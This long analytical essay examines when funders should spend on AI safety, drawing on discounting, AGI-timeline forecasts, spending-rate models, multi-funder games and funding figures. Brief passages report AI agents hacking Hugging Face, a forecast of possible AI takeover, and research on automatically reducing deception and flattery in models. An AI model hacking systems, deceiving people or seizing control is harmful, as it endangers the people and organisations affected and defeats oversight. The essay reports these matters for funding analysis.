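The table shows the minimum yearly growth in what a dollar buys for saving to be worthwhile at a 7% return. A negative figure means saving is worthwhile even if a dollar buys slightly less next year.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No discounting | 2% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2% | 0% | 3% |
| 15% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 30% | 34% | 36% | 40% |

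Moving from no discounting to a 5% rate raises the threshold by five or six percentage points, while doubling the chance of AGI from 15% to 30% raises it by 24 points. Two funders who disagree about when to spend are therefore more likely to disagree about when AGI will arrive than about how to discount.

The rule applies only to the next dollar, not to the whole fund. A funder who spends everything this year ends up funding weak projects and has nothing left for good ones later, so it is usually best to spread the money over several years.

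### Models with and without a deadline

In 2020, Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, compared giving now with giving a century later. In his simplest model, spending permanently lowers the risk of extinction, and each further halving of the risk costs the same amount. Saved money grows at the interest rate, while the chance that anyone survives to use it shrinks at the rate of extinction. Donors should therefore save whenever the interest rate is higher than the yearly chance of extinction. The published estimates of that chance he used averaged 0.23%, and the highest was 0.71%. Almost any investment earns more than that, so saving was nearly always better.

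That result depends on the assumption that a donor who misses this century can do just as much good with each dollar in the next one, provided humanity survives. If most of the danger comes from a single technology that may arrive within years, the relevant risk is that of giving too late, which can be far higher than 0.71%. The case for saving was also weaker in Dickens's variants where a reduction in risk wore off after a century, or where early gifts persuaded other people to give.

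He later built a model in which AGI arrives at an uncertain date and everyone dies unless safety researchers have done enough work by then, though nobody knows how much is enough. Each decade, a funder decides how much to spend. With a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% of capital a year. If the median date was a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it was a decade away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year for the first decade.

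Those spending rates are low for such a serious danger, partly because of an assumption that money left over after a safe AGI is still valuable. In an earlier draft, where leftover money was worth nothing, Dickens found that the funder should spend a much larger share, and under some conditions all of it. The draft's assumption seems more realistic for a fund dedicated to AI safety, since a safe AGI would probably make the world so rich that a few billion dollars of charity would hardly matter. A donor who also cares about malaria has a better reason to save, but could spend that money on malaria today.

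### The 2022 case for spending faster

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model in which leftover money has no value. One funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence. Research means knowledge, trained people and safe models. Influence means control over how others develop AGI, through personal connections or policy.

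Research and influence are each modeled as a stock that grows with spending and decays with time. A year's growth in research is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces 23% more growth. For influence the power is 0.2, and the gain is 15%. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because the developers a funder has influence over may fall behind others. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

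The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, which determines the chance that AGI goes well. The relationship is S-shaped. In the model's hard case, the chance of success is 4% if AGI arrives at once. Ten extra units of preparedness raise 4% to about 6%, but the same ten units raise 50% to 62%. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and r is the discount rate. Cook and Corlouer set r at 2%, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work useless, so r is a hazard rate and includes no impatience.

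The next table gives the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Ranges appear where the paper gives different figures in different places.

| Chance of success if AGI came at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

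Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year in 2022. They compared the best spending schedule with spending 4% a year indefinitely. The best schedule was 38% better when AGI was likely by 2030 and safety was easy, but less than 2% better when AGI was likely by 2050 and safety was hard.

Because the curve is S-shaped, the best spending rate in the hard case can be the fastest or among the slowest, depending on how much time is left. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades left and a long way to go does better to let the fund grow first.

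Cook and Corlouer also tried discount rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and the funder spent more in the early years as the rate rose. A stripped-down calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Keep their power of 0.3 for research, ignore influence and the S-shape, and assume that money earns 7% and that h never changes. The marginal value of a dollar should then be the same in every year, which means that spending changes from one year to the next by a factor of

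[(1 + i)(1 − h)/(1 + r)]^(1/0.7)

With h at 15% and no discounting, this is 0.87, so spending falls by 13% a year and must start at 18% of the fund to use it up exactly. A discount rate of 0.5% raises the starting share to 19%, and a rate of 5% to 24%. Changing h makes far more difference. Without discounting, the funder should spend 4% a year if h is 5% and 38% if h is 30%, nearly the same range that Cook and Corlouer found with about 40 adjustable inputs.

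Those inputs are the model's main weakness. Cook chose the estimates himself and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. When he drew nearly all of them at random instead, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are still higher than what funders were already spending, but much closer to it than 35% is. The model also leaves out research paid for by anyone else and the possibility that spending could delay AGI.

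Saving also carries the risk that wealth loses its value before it is spent. The paper counted $32.3 billion of wealth behind effective altruism, and $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. The expected return on saving has to include the chance of such a loss. Most of the new money for AI safety is again tied to the value of a few companies.

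### The forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ enough to change whether funders should spend now or save. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. But in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

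A median forecast of 2050 corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 3%. Saving at a 7% return is then better than spending now, even if a dollar buys slightly less safety next year. A median of 2030 corresponds to a yearly chance of about 16%, and saving is better only if a dollar buys 11% more safety next year. For a funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight, the chance in the coming year is 9.5%, and saving is better only if a dollar buys just over 3% more.

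That funder also has a reason to spend faster now than later, as in Cook's random draws. Every year without AGI is evidence for the later forecast, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the funder's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI would have fallen to about 8%.

The 2050 forecast is probably too late to serve as a deadline. AI could become dangerous, or companies could settle on a design that is hard to change, well before AI outperforms good professionals at every desk job. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, now has a team preparing for AGI to arrive early.

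Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline had a median eight years away, and a median of 2030 is now four years away. A funder with a 2030 median therefore has more reason to spend quickly than any funder in their table, unless safety research is about to become much cheaper.

### Waiting for AI to make research cheaper

Safety research may soon get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of safety research fell at the same rate, saving would be better than spending now as long as the yearly chance of AGI was below about 93%.

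But safety research also needs people, and their time isn't getting cheaper. Suppose a project spends 10% of its budget on AI and the rest on staff and other costs that stay the same. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the project will cost 0.9 + 0.1/13, or about 0.91 times its original cost. A dollar then buys 10% more, which is barely enough to justify saving in the first example. A second 13-fold fall adds less than 1%, because AI is by then a tiny part of the cost. If AI already made up half the budget, a dollar would buy 86% more after the first fall, and saving would be better at any yearly chance of AGI below about 50%.

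So the argument for waiting depends on how much of the researchers' own work AI takes over. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can already do safety research well when a test shows whether a method has worked.

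AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. Better models have not so far shown better judgement on this test, so a funder can't count on AI judgement improving soon.

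Human work may even become more expensive. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and he expects safety organisations to raise salaries.

Cheaper safety research is also likely to coincide with an earlier AGI, since AI that speeds up safety work speeds up other AI research too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Suppose such help lets a dollar buy 50% more safety next year but raises the yearly chance of AGI to 40%. The left side of the rule is then 1.07 × 0.6 × 1.5, or about 0.96, so spending now is better than saving.

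Cook and Corlouer did not expect this omission to change their results much. That was reasonable in 2022, but the omission is now the part of their model that most needs revising. A funder who updated the model would probably save some money for well-defined technical problems and spend faster on work AI won't soon be able to do.

### Work that can't wait

Extra money can't make up for lost time when each step of a project depends on the one before. If a research programme has four stages that take a year and $10 million each, and AGI is four years away, a funder with $40 million who starts now can finish. One who waits a year has almost $43 million but can complete only three stages. AI might shorten the stages, though experiments that follow people or institutions over time are hard to speed up. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder should also spend faster when research is highly sequential,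 a result they found surprising and did not explain.

Training people takes years as well. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If the $250,000 had been invested at 7%, it would have grown to about $400,000, or $4,000 for each member of one current cohort. Berger chose MATS as an example of success, so the average early grant surely did less well. But an early grant only needs to be moderately successful to outperform an investment fund.

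Trained people are also difficult to find at short notice. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. A funder who had saved that money until July could not have created a comparable organisation in time.

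Cook and Corlouer included last-minute spending in one version of their model. An alarm goes off six months before AGI, and the funder can spend a tenth of the remaining money before AGI arrives. They assumed that only a few researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the access needed for useful work, so doubling the emergency research budget would produce less than 4% more research. Adding the alarm still raised the value of the best plan by 36%. Perhaps surprisingly, it also made faster spending before the alarm worthwhile. One likely reason is that, in the model, earlier research and influence make the emergency work more productive.

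Some work loses its value at a date unrelated to AGI. Advice on a safety law is useful before legislators vote, and a method for auditing computing power is most useful before companies build the data centres. For such work, h is close to 100% once the date is near, and no plausible investment return makes up for missing it.

### What large funders do now

Funders are spending much faster than in 2022, though this varies greatly by funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects estimates of giving to AI safety, many of them best guesses from public information.

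| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Including smaller funders raises the total from roughly $550 million to $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

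Coefficient gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes, including more than $200 million from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied about $800 million. That is about 4% of the couple's fortune, which Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts at $20 billion. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. If Good Ventures supplies the same share, it will give about 8% of the fortune, more than a 7% return would replace. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz "approach a spend-down rate", meaning that they give money away faster than it grows.

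Coefficient's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. According to Berger, better AI had made experimental safety work easier, and the main obstacles were now money and trained people rather than a lack of promising research directions. Easier research therefore led Coefficient to spend more immediately rather than wait for further improvements.

Berger also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might do more good by helping to start organisations that could use large grants in 2027 and 2028. This approach saves money for later but uses staff time now. It makes sense when people who can find and build good projects are scarce, since a funder can invest unspent money but can't store unused working hours.

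The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, spends far more slowly. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including two grants of about $1 million each for AI safety, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it awarded about $41 million and ended the year with a stake worth $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites the foundation's tax filing. The 2025 awards equaled 0.02% of the foundation's assets, although it had acquired nearly all of those assets only that October.

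In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) to spend at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes, from curing diseases to helping communities. By December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. The full $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's stake.

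Much less of this goes to AI safety. In *AI 時代的韌性* ("Resilience in the Age of AI"), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba described a first round of more than $130 million, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Zaremba argued that people took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but will have only years for AI, so they must build safeguards alongside the technology. That is an argument for spending quickly. The foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases over the coming years. If half of that is for AI resilience, the $250 million in the table is 2% of that share, less than funders were spending when Cook and Corlouer called for more.

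The foundation has good reasons for a slow first year. It is new, has few staff for AI safety, and holds shares that are harder to sell than an ordinary investment. We therefore shouldn't infer a low discount rate from these figures. By 2029, though, these would no longer be good reasons for spending only 0.6%.

The largest uncertainty is what founders and employees of AI companies will do with their wealth. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company matches its employees' donations. The pledges are not legally binding. Ransohoff estimated that the two companies' share sales would create $370 billion of charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to almost $40 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* considers 10% plausible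 but stresses that both the rate and the companies' valuations are highly uncertain. If only a twentieth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would more than double the field's 2026 budget, and a dollar given before then would probably buy more than one given afterwards.

Tax rules make it easy to delay. Many of these donors will use donor-advised funds, which let them take the tax deduction when they contribute shares and choose the charities later. Fortune (2026) reports that these funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. It also reports that donors can put off the choice for twelve years or forever. That payout rate would be fast enough for almost every case in Cook and Corlouer's table, but it is an average, and some accounts may pay out nothing. A donor waiting for research to become cheaper could guard against present bias by writing down in advance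 what would end the wait, such as two years with no increase in how much safety a dollar buys.

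## What happens when funders with different discount rates pay for the same work?

A funder deciding when to spend also has to consider what other funders will do, and those funders may discount at very different rates. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined 927 estimates from 56 studies, most of which asked people to choose between a reward soon and a larger one later. The average rate was 80% a year. Correcting for researchers' tendency to leave out zero and negative results lowers it to 33% with their preferred method, and to as low as 15% with others. The macroeconomic models that Growiec and Prettner cite use about 5%.

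That gap exaggerates how little people care about the future. A student who takes $100 today over $130 next year may just be short of cash, and Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, explain that such choices partly reflect things other than time preference. But people differ even within a single study. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite a study in which individual rates ranged from zero to 70% a year.

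Philanthropists' views about other people's welfare are more relevant here. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) cites a survey that asked donors in the effective altruism community about their time preference. Of the 377 who answered, 44% reported a pure time preference of zero and 10% reported 5% a year or more. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how much money each group controls. Experts disagree too, including the discounting specialists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed. In 2001, Martin Weitzman asked many economists for a rate to use on long-term projects. Their answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, according to *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023).

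### Two funders and one cause

Trammell models two funders of a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Each funder has a fixed sum to spend on it and decides only when. Unspent money earns the same safe return for both. The benefit in any year depends on their combined spending that year, and each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The funders agree about all this and differ only in their time preference.

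In a simple model with two periods and no interest, the benefit in each period is the logarithm of total spending, so one more unit adds 1/x when spending is already x. The impatient funder has 60 and gives later benefits half weight, while the patient funder has 40 and weights both periods equally.

Suppose the impatient funder spends all 60 of its units now and the patient funder saves all 40 of its units for later. One more unit would add about 0.017 (1/60) if spent now and 0.025 (1/40) if spent later, so the patient funder does better to wait. The impatient funder values the later gain at only 0.0125, so it does better to spend now. Neither would gain by moving any money, and this is the only division for which that is true. Later work gets 40, which is between the 33 that the impatient funder would choose if it controlled all the money and the 50 that the patient funder would choose.

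With many periods, the impatient funder pays for all the work before a single handover date, and the patient funder pays for all the work after it. This is because the later a benefit comes, the more weight the patient funder gives it compared with the impatient funder. So if the patient funder is willing to pay for work in 2040 instead of saving for 2041, the impatient funder prefers 2040 even more strongly and will pay for nothing in 2041 or later.

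This happens however small the difference in rates. If two funders with equal budgets and logarithmic benefits discount at 2% and 2.1%, Trammell's formulas imply that the 2% funder spends nothing for 33 years, leaving the other to pay for all the work. The disagreement hardly changes total spending, which starts at 2.1% of their combined money, just as it would if both discounted at 2.1%.

### Why the impatient funder gains by moving first

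Larger differences do affect the work, partly because the impatient funder can exploit the other's patience. If the impatient funder spends quickly and runs out of money early, the patient one will pay for the work because it doesn't want it to go unfunded. The patient funder might want to threaten to withhold its money, but carrying out the threat would only damage its own cause.

Write B₁ and δ₁ for the impatient funder's budget and discount rate, and B₂ and δ₂ for the patient funder's. With logarithmic benefits, the handover comes after

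T = (1/δ₁) × ln[1 + k × (B₁δ₁)/(B₂δ₂)]

years. If both funders commit to a schedule at the same moment, k is 1. If the impatient one moves first, k is e^(δ₂/δ₁ − 1), which is always below 1, so the handover comes sooner. The table applies the formula to discount rates of 5% and 1%.

| Patient funder's share of the money | Handover if both commit at once | Handover if the impatient funder moves first |
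|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 years | 61 years |
| 50% | 36 years | 24 years |
| 90% | 9 years | 4 years |

When both funders commit at the same time, spending passes smoothly from one to the other. If the impatient funder commits first and the budgets are equal, spending falls by 55% on the day of the handover.

Real funders watch each other and adjust rather than formally taking turns, and Trammell finds that this allows many stable outcomes. Only one of these has a clean handover in all circumstances, and in it the impatient funder gets its first-mover advantage. It is also the only outcome that matches what funders would do if the game had a distant but definite end.

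The advantage depends on the impatient funder trusting that the patient one will eventually pay. Without that trust, the impatient funder has no reason to rush, so it spends 5% a year, as it would alone. If the budgets are equal, the patient funder then starts paying after 28 years, and from that point it gets the total spending it wants. Trammell notes that slow-spending philanthropists do meet this kind of doubt.

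Both funders would gain from avoiding the sudden drop. Trammell proves that any outcome they both prefer to the handover can also be stable, as long as each can see what the other is spending and will go back to the handover if the other cheats. Under one simple agreement, each spends at the rate it would choose as the only funder, here 5% and 1% a year. With logarithmic benefits, this is efficient, meaning no other schedule would be better for both. If the budgets are equal, the agreement is worth as much to the impatient funder as a 7% rise in total spending in every year, and to the patient one as a 1% rise.

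Such agreements are harder to keep when one party is very impatient, because a future penalty deters it less. Trammell applies this to treaties between governments and notes that the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017 coincided with a shift to higher official discount rates. This is weak evidence, since a new administration made both changes and had other reasons for leaving.

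### What a minimum payout costs

American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. A 2021 Senate bill would have extended payout requirements to donor-advised funds. Rules like these are meant to get money to charities sooner, but other funders may react to them.

In the two-period example, suppose a rule requires the patient funder to spend half of its 40 now. The impatient funder wants total spending of 67 now and 33 later, and it can get this by spending 47 of its own money now and saving 13. Spending on later work falls from 40 to 33. Because the impatient funder adjusts its own spending, the total is split as if it owned all the money. The patient funder would give up about 3 of its 40 to avoid the rule.

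Trammell finds that a payout rule can cost a patient funder nearly its whole budget if that funder holds a small enough share of the money. The rule makes it spend while the cause is already well funded, instead of waiting until the larger, impatient funder has spent most of its money and a dollar does far more good. A cap on how fast the impatient funder may spend never costs the impatient funder nearly as much.

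Suppose a patient funder has $10 million and an impatient one has $90 million, they again discount at 1% and 5%, and a rule makes the patient one spend 5% a year. Their combined spending in year 200 would be worth about $230 in today's money, after allowing for interest, compared with about $25,000 without the rule. Trammell's formulas imply that the rule is as bad for the patient funder as losing all but $8 of its $10 million and being free to wait. It would then invest the $8 for 341 years.

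The mathematics is right, but the example shows that the result depends heavily on the cause still needing money centuries from now. In the two-period example, a patient funder with less than a third of the money would lose nothing from the rule, because the impatient funder would pay for some of the later work anyway.

For AI safety the horizon is probably much shorter. Suppose the arrival of AGI has a hazard rate of 10% a year, and neither the money nor the work is any use afterward. That adds ten percentage points to both discount rates, making them 11% and 15%, which are much closer in proportion. If the patient funder held a tenth of the money, it would now give up about 12% of its budget to escape a rule that made it spend 15% a year. If it held a hundredth, it would give up about 23%. The actual American minimum of 5% should cost it less.

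Trammell also argues that critics shouldn't treat slow payouts as proof of tax avoidance, because a patient donor may be waiting for good reasons. That is fair, but slow payouts don't prove patience either, because a donor who keeps putting off the decision out of present bias also pays out slowly.

### When a group has to agree on one plan

Funders who pool their money or sit on the same board need a single spending schedule, and so a single way of weighing later benefits against earlier ones.

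Gollier and Zeckhauser show that when a group shares an income efficiently, its discount rate is an average of its members' rates. The weights depend on how well each member tolerates changes in consumption. Under the usual assumption that richer people tolerate them better, the group's rate falls as the horizon lengthens.

Suppose that two members of a group discount at 20% and 5%, have logarithmic utility and start with equal consumption. The group's discount rate is then the average of their rates, weighted by each member's share of consumption. The impatient member consumes more early on in return for less later, so the group's rate falls from 12.5% at the start to 7.7% after ten years and 5.2% after thirty. An extra dollar in year thirty would go almost entirely to the patient member, so it makes sense to use nearly that member's rate.

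Members can't divide safety from AI like this. A research programme that lowers the chance of a disaster in 2056 lowers it for both members, and neither can trade a share of that safety for more in 2030. A group that shares one outcome could instead average its members' discount factors. With equal weights, this gives the same falling discount rate as in the example, but it creates a different problem.

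The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that when people with different discount rates share the same stream of benefits, a group rule that respects unanimity must be either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. A rule respects unanimity if it ranks one plan above another whenever every member does, and it is dictatorial if it always follows one member's time preference. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, adds that the inconsistency of non-dictatorial rules of this kind is a present bias.

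The reason is easiest to see for weighted averages. Suppose that one member multiplies benefits by a for each year of delay and the other by b, and that the group gives them weights w and 1 − w. A group that applies this rule afresh every year will keep to its plans only if its discount factor for two years is the square of its factor for one. But the difference between the two is

wa² + (1 − w)b² − [wa + (1 − w)b]² = w(1 − w)(a − b)²

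which is zero only if the members have the same discount factor or one of them has all the weight.

For example, suppose that in 2026 the same two members, with equal votes, decide when to spend a reserve that could buy 10 units of safety work in 2036 or 11 units in 2037. The patient member always prefers to wait until 2037, since the 10% growth exceeds their 5% discount rate, and the impatient member always prefers 2036. Averaging their discount factors gives the 2036 option a value of 3.88 and the 2037 option 3.96, so the group plans to wait. But in 2036, the 10 units are available immediately and the 11 units a year later are worth only 9.8, so the group spends the reserve even though neither member has changed their mind.

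The same inconsistency can also cause endless delay. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, consider an AI agent acting for two hotel owners, Alice and Bob. Each earns $3 million a year, but could pay $1 million once to expand and earn $6 million a year afterwards. Alice multiplies benefits by two-thirds for each year of delay and Bob by one-third, both extremely impatient rates. Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never does. The plan with the highest combined value, $14.1 million, is to wait two years and then expand. But if the agent didn't track how long it had waited and recalculated the best plan every year, it would always choose to wait two more years. The hotel would never expand, and the combined value would be $13.5 million. Bahmani and colleagues show that the agent can avoid this by keeping count of the years.

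A committee can avoid its reversal in a similar way, by changing the members' weights over time. Under a rule that Alcalá credits to Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal, the committee multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the reserve example, the patient member's weight would rise from 50% in 2026 to 79% in 2036. Waiting for the 11 units would then be worth 10.2, compared with 10 for not waiting, so the group would keep to its plan.

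This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the group no longer uses the same rule each year. Alcalá explains this with three properties that Yoram Halevy distinguished. Stationarity means moving two benefits later by the same amount doesn't change which one the group prefers today. Time invariance means the group judges the same delays the same way whenever it meets. Time consistency means the group doesn't reverse its choice between two dated benefits as they get closer. Any two of these properties imply the third. A group with changing weights gives up stationarity and time invariance but keeps time consistency.

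Changing the weights solves the problem in theory, and Alcalá shows that changing weights can arise from efficient sharing in an economy with saving. But a board would find them hard to accept. The impatient member would have to agree at the start that the patient member will have 98% of the weight after thirty years. New board members would probably also expect an equal vote, which would bring back the reversals.

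The other option is to consider only plans that later meetings won't overturn. Deng and colleagues apply this approach to a group deciding when to stop something. There can be several such plans, and in some of their examples none is best in every situation the group might face. If the group in the reserve example can't bind itself, it should at least expect to spend the money in 2036 and choose its earlier grants accordingly.

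### Where AI safety doesn't fit these models

The funders in Trammell's model agree about everything except time preference, but funders of AI safety often disagree about when AGI will arrive, which has much the same effect as different discount rates. Suppose two funders with equal budgets both have a pure time preference of 1%, but one puts the hazard rate of AGI at 15% a year and the other at 5%. They act as if their discount rates were 16% and 6%, and the one who expects AGI later holds back for five and a half years. If the other funder is right, AGI will more likely than not have arrived by then.

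Two funders can disagree about how much later welfare matters without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about AGI, at least one is mistaken, and evidence could change that funder's mind. Treating a disagreement about AGI as a difference in patience and compromising halfway would ignore that evidence.

Trammell's main model also treats each year's spending as a separate good that is gone when the year ends, whereas safety research can build on earlier research. If work bought now stays fully useful later in the two-period example, the patient funder gains nothing by saving, because a unit spent now helps in both periods. Both funders therefore spend everything now. But in Cook and Corlouer's model, influence over AI developers fades much faster than research, so a patient funder has a better reason to save money for influence.

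Trammell extends his model to spending with lasting benefits, such as preventing extinction, and finds that patient funders may still want to wait. Suppose a funder could make a grant that lowers the risk of extinction this year, or invest the money for ten years and achieve a 30% larger reduction then. Either way, if the grant works, humanity survives in all the years that follow. Ignoring other dangers, the later reduction must be at least 10% larger to justify waiting at a 1% discount rate, and 63% larger at a 5% rate, so only the funder with the 1% rate should wait. But if the investment would achieve a smaller reduction in ten years than the grant would today, perhaps because most of the danger will have passed, both funders should spend now.

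The models also assume that every dollar advances a goal both funders share. In AI safety, one funder may pay for research inside AI companies that another thinks is useless or speeds up dangerous development. If the patient funder in the two-period example believed only half of the other's work was useful, it would spend 5 of its 40 now, and if it thought none of the work was useful, it would spend 20. If it thought the work was harmful, it might spend even more to counteract the damage, and the two funders would be working against each other whatever their discount rates.

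## Do mismatched discount rates distort the allocation of safety effort?

Funders, companies and governments discount later harm at different rates, but that doesn't necessarily mean safety money goes to the wrong places. Calling an allocation distorted requires a standard for comparison, which here is the total risk that an AI catastrophe ever happens. An allocation is distorted if moving a dollar, a researcher or a unit of computing power to another project or date would lower that risk.

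Write R for that chance and x₁, x₂ and so on for the resources in each project. Total risk is as low as the budget allows when the last unit does equal good in every project that receives any:

−∂R/∂x₁ = −∂R/∂x₂ = …

If the last researcher in one project lowers the risk by more than the last researcher in another, somebody should move.

This standard counts a catastrophe in 2056 as heavily as one in 2031, so someone with a 5% discount rate can reject it. Some reallocations, like replacing a useless test with a good one, avoid this dispute because they make it less likely that a catastrophe will have happened by any given date. Moving people from work on today's models to theory that will matter in 2050 is more contentious, since it may raise the risk in 2028.

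### When different rates do no damage

In this invented example, a company and a foundation together employ 500 safety researchers. Tests of current models would help prevent a catastrophe five years away, and basic theory would help prevent one thirty years away. Putting n people on tests lowers total risk by 0.1√n percentage points, and putting m people on theory lowers it by 0.2√m points. The best division is 100 on tests and 400 on theory, which lowers the risk by 5 points.

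The company discounts at 15% a year, which gives the earlier catastrophe a weight of 0.50 and the later one 0.015, so it puts all its researchers on tests. The foundation doesn't discount. If the company employs 100 of the researchers and the foundation 400, the foundation sees that the company has covered the tests and puts all its own researchers on theory. This is the best division, even though the two use very different discount rates.

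If the company instead has 400 researchers and the foundation has 100, each still specialises in the same way, but the risk falls by only 4 points, and moving one person from tests to theory would lower it by another 0.0075 points. The same two discount rates are therefore harmless in one case and waste a fifth of the possible benefit in the other. The waste depends on how much work the patient party can pay for, much as it does when an impatient funder pays for early work and leaves later work to a patient one.

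The harmless case also requires each party to know what the other is doing and to agree about what the work achieves. Safety funders often disagree about what it achieves.

### How far apart are people's beliefs?

At a discount rate of 2%, a harm five years away has 1.8 times the weight it has at 15%. The ratio is 3.3 for a harm ten years away and 37 for one thirty years away. Two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 25% differ by a factor of 25, however far away the harm is. The difference in discount rates therefore matters less than the difference in those beliefs for harms less than about 27 years away.

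The comparison depends on which rates and beliefs one picks. Discount rates of 2% and 15% are already far apart, since 2% is the median among experts on discounting and 15% is more than most companies' investors require. The main survey behind beliefs such as 1% and 25% helps show whether that pair is just as extreme. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Different groups each answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

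| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

When asked about extremely bad outcomes in general, such as human extinction, one researcher in ten gave them a probability of at least 25%, which is enough researchers that the view is not eccentric.

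The table also allows a fairer comparison, between people who disagree by an ordinary amount. In the first row, the median is 5% and the interquartile range is 19 points, so the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%, at least 4.8 times the lower quartile. Nearly all of the discounting experts accepted a social discount rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Present values calculated at those two rates differ by a factor of 4.8 only for outcomes 80 years away.

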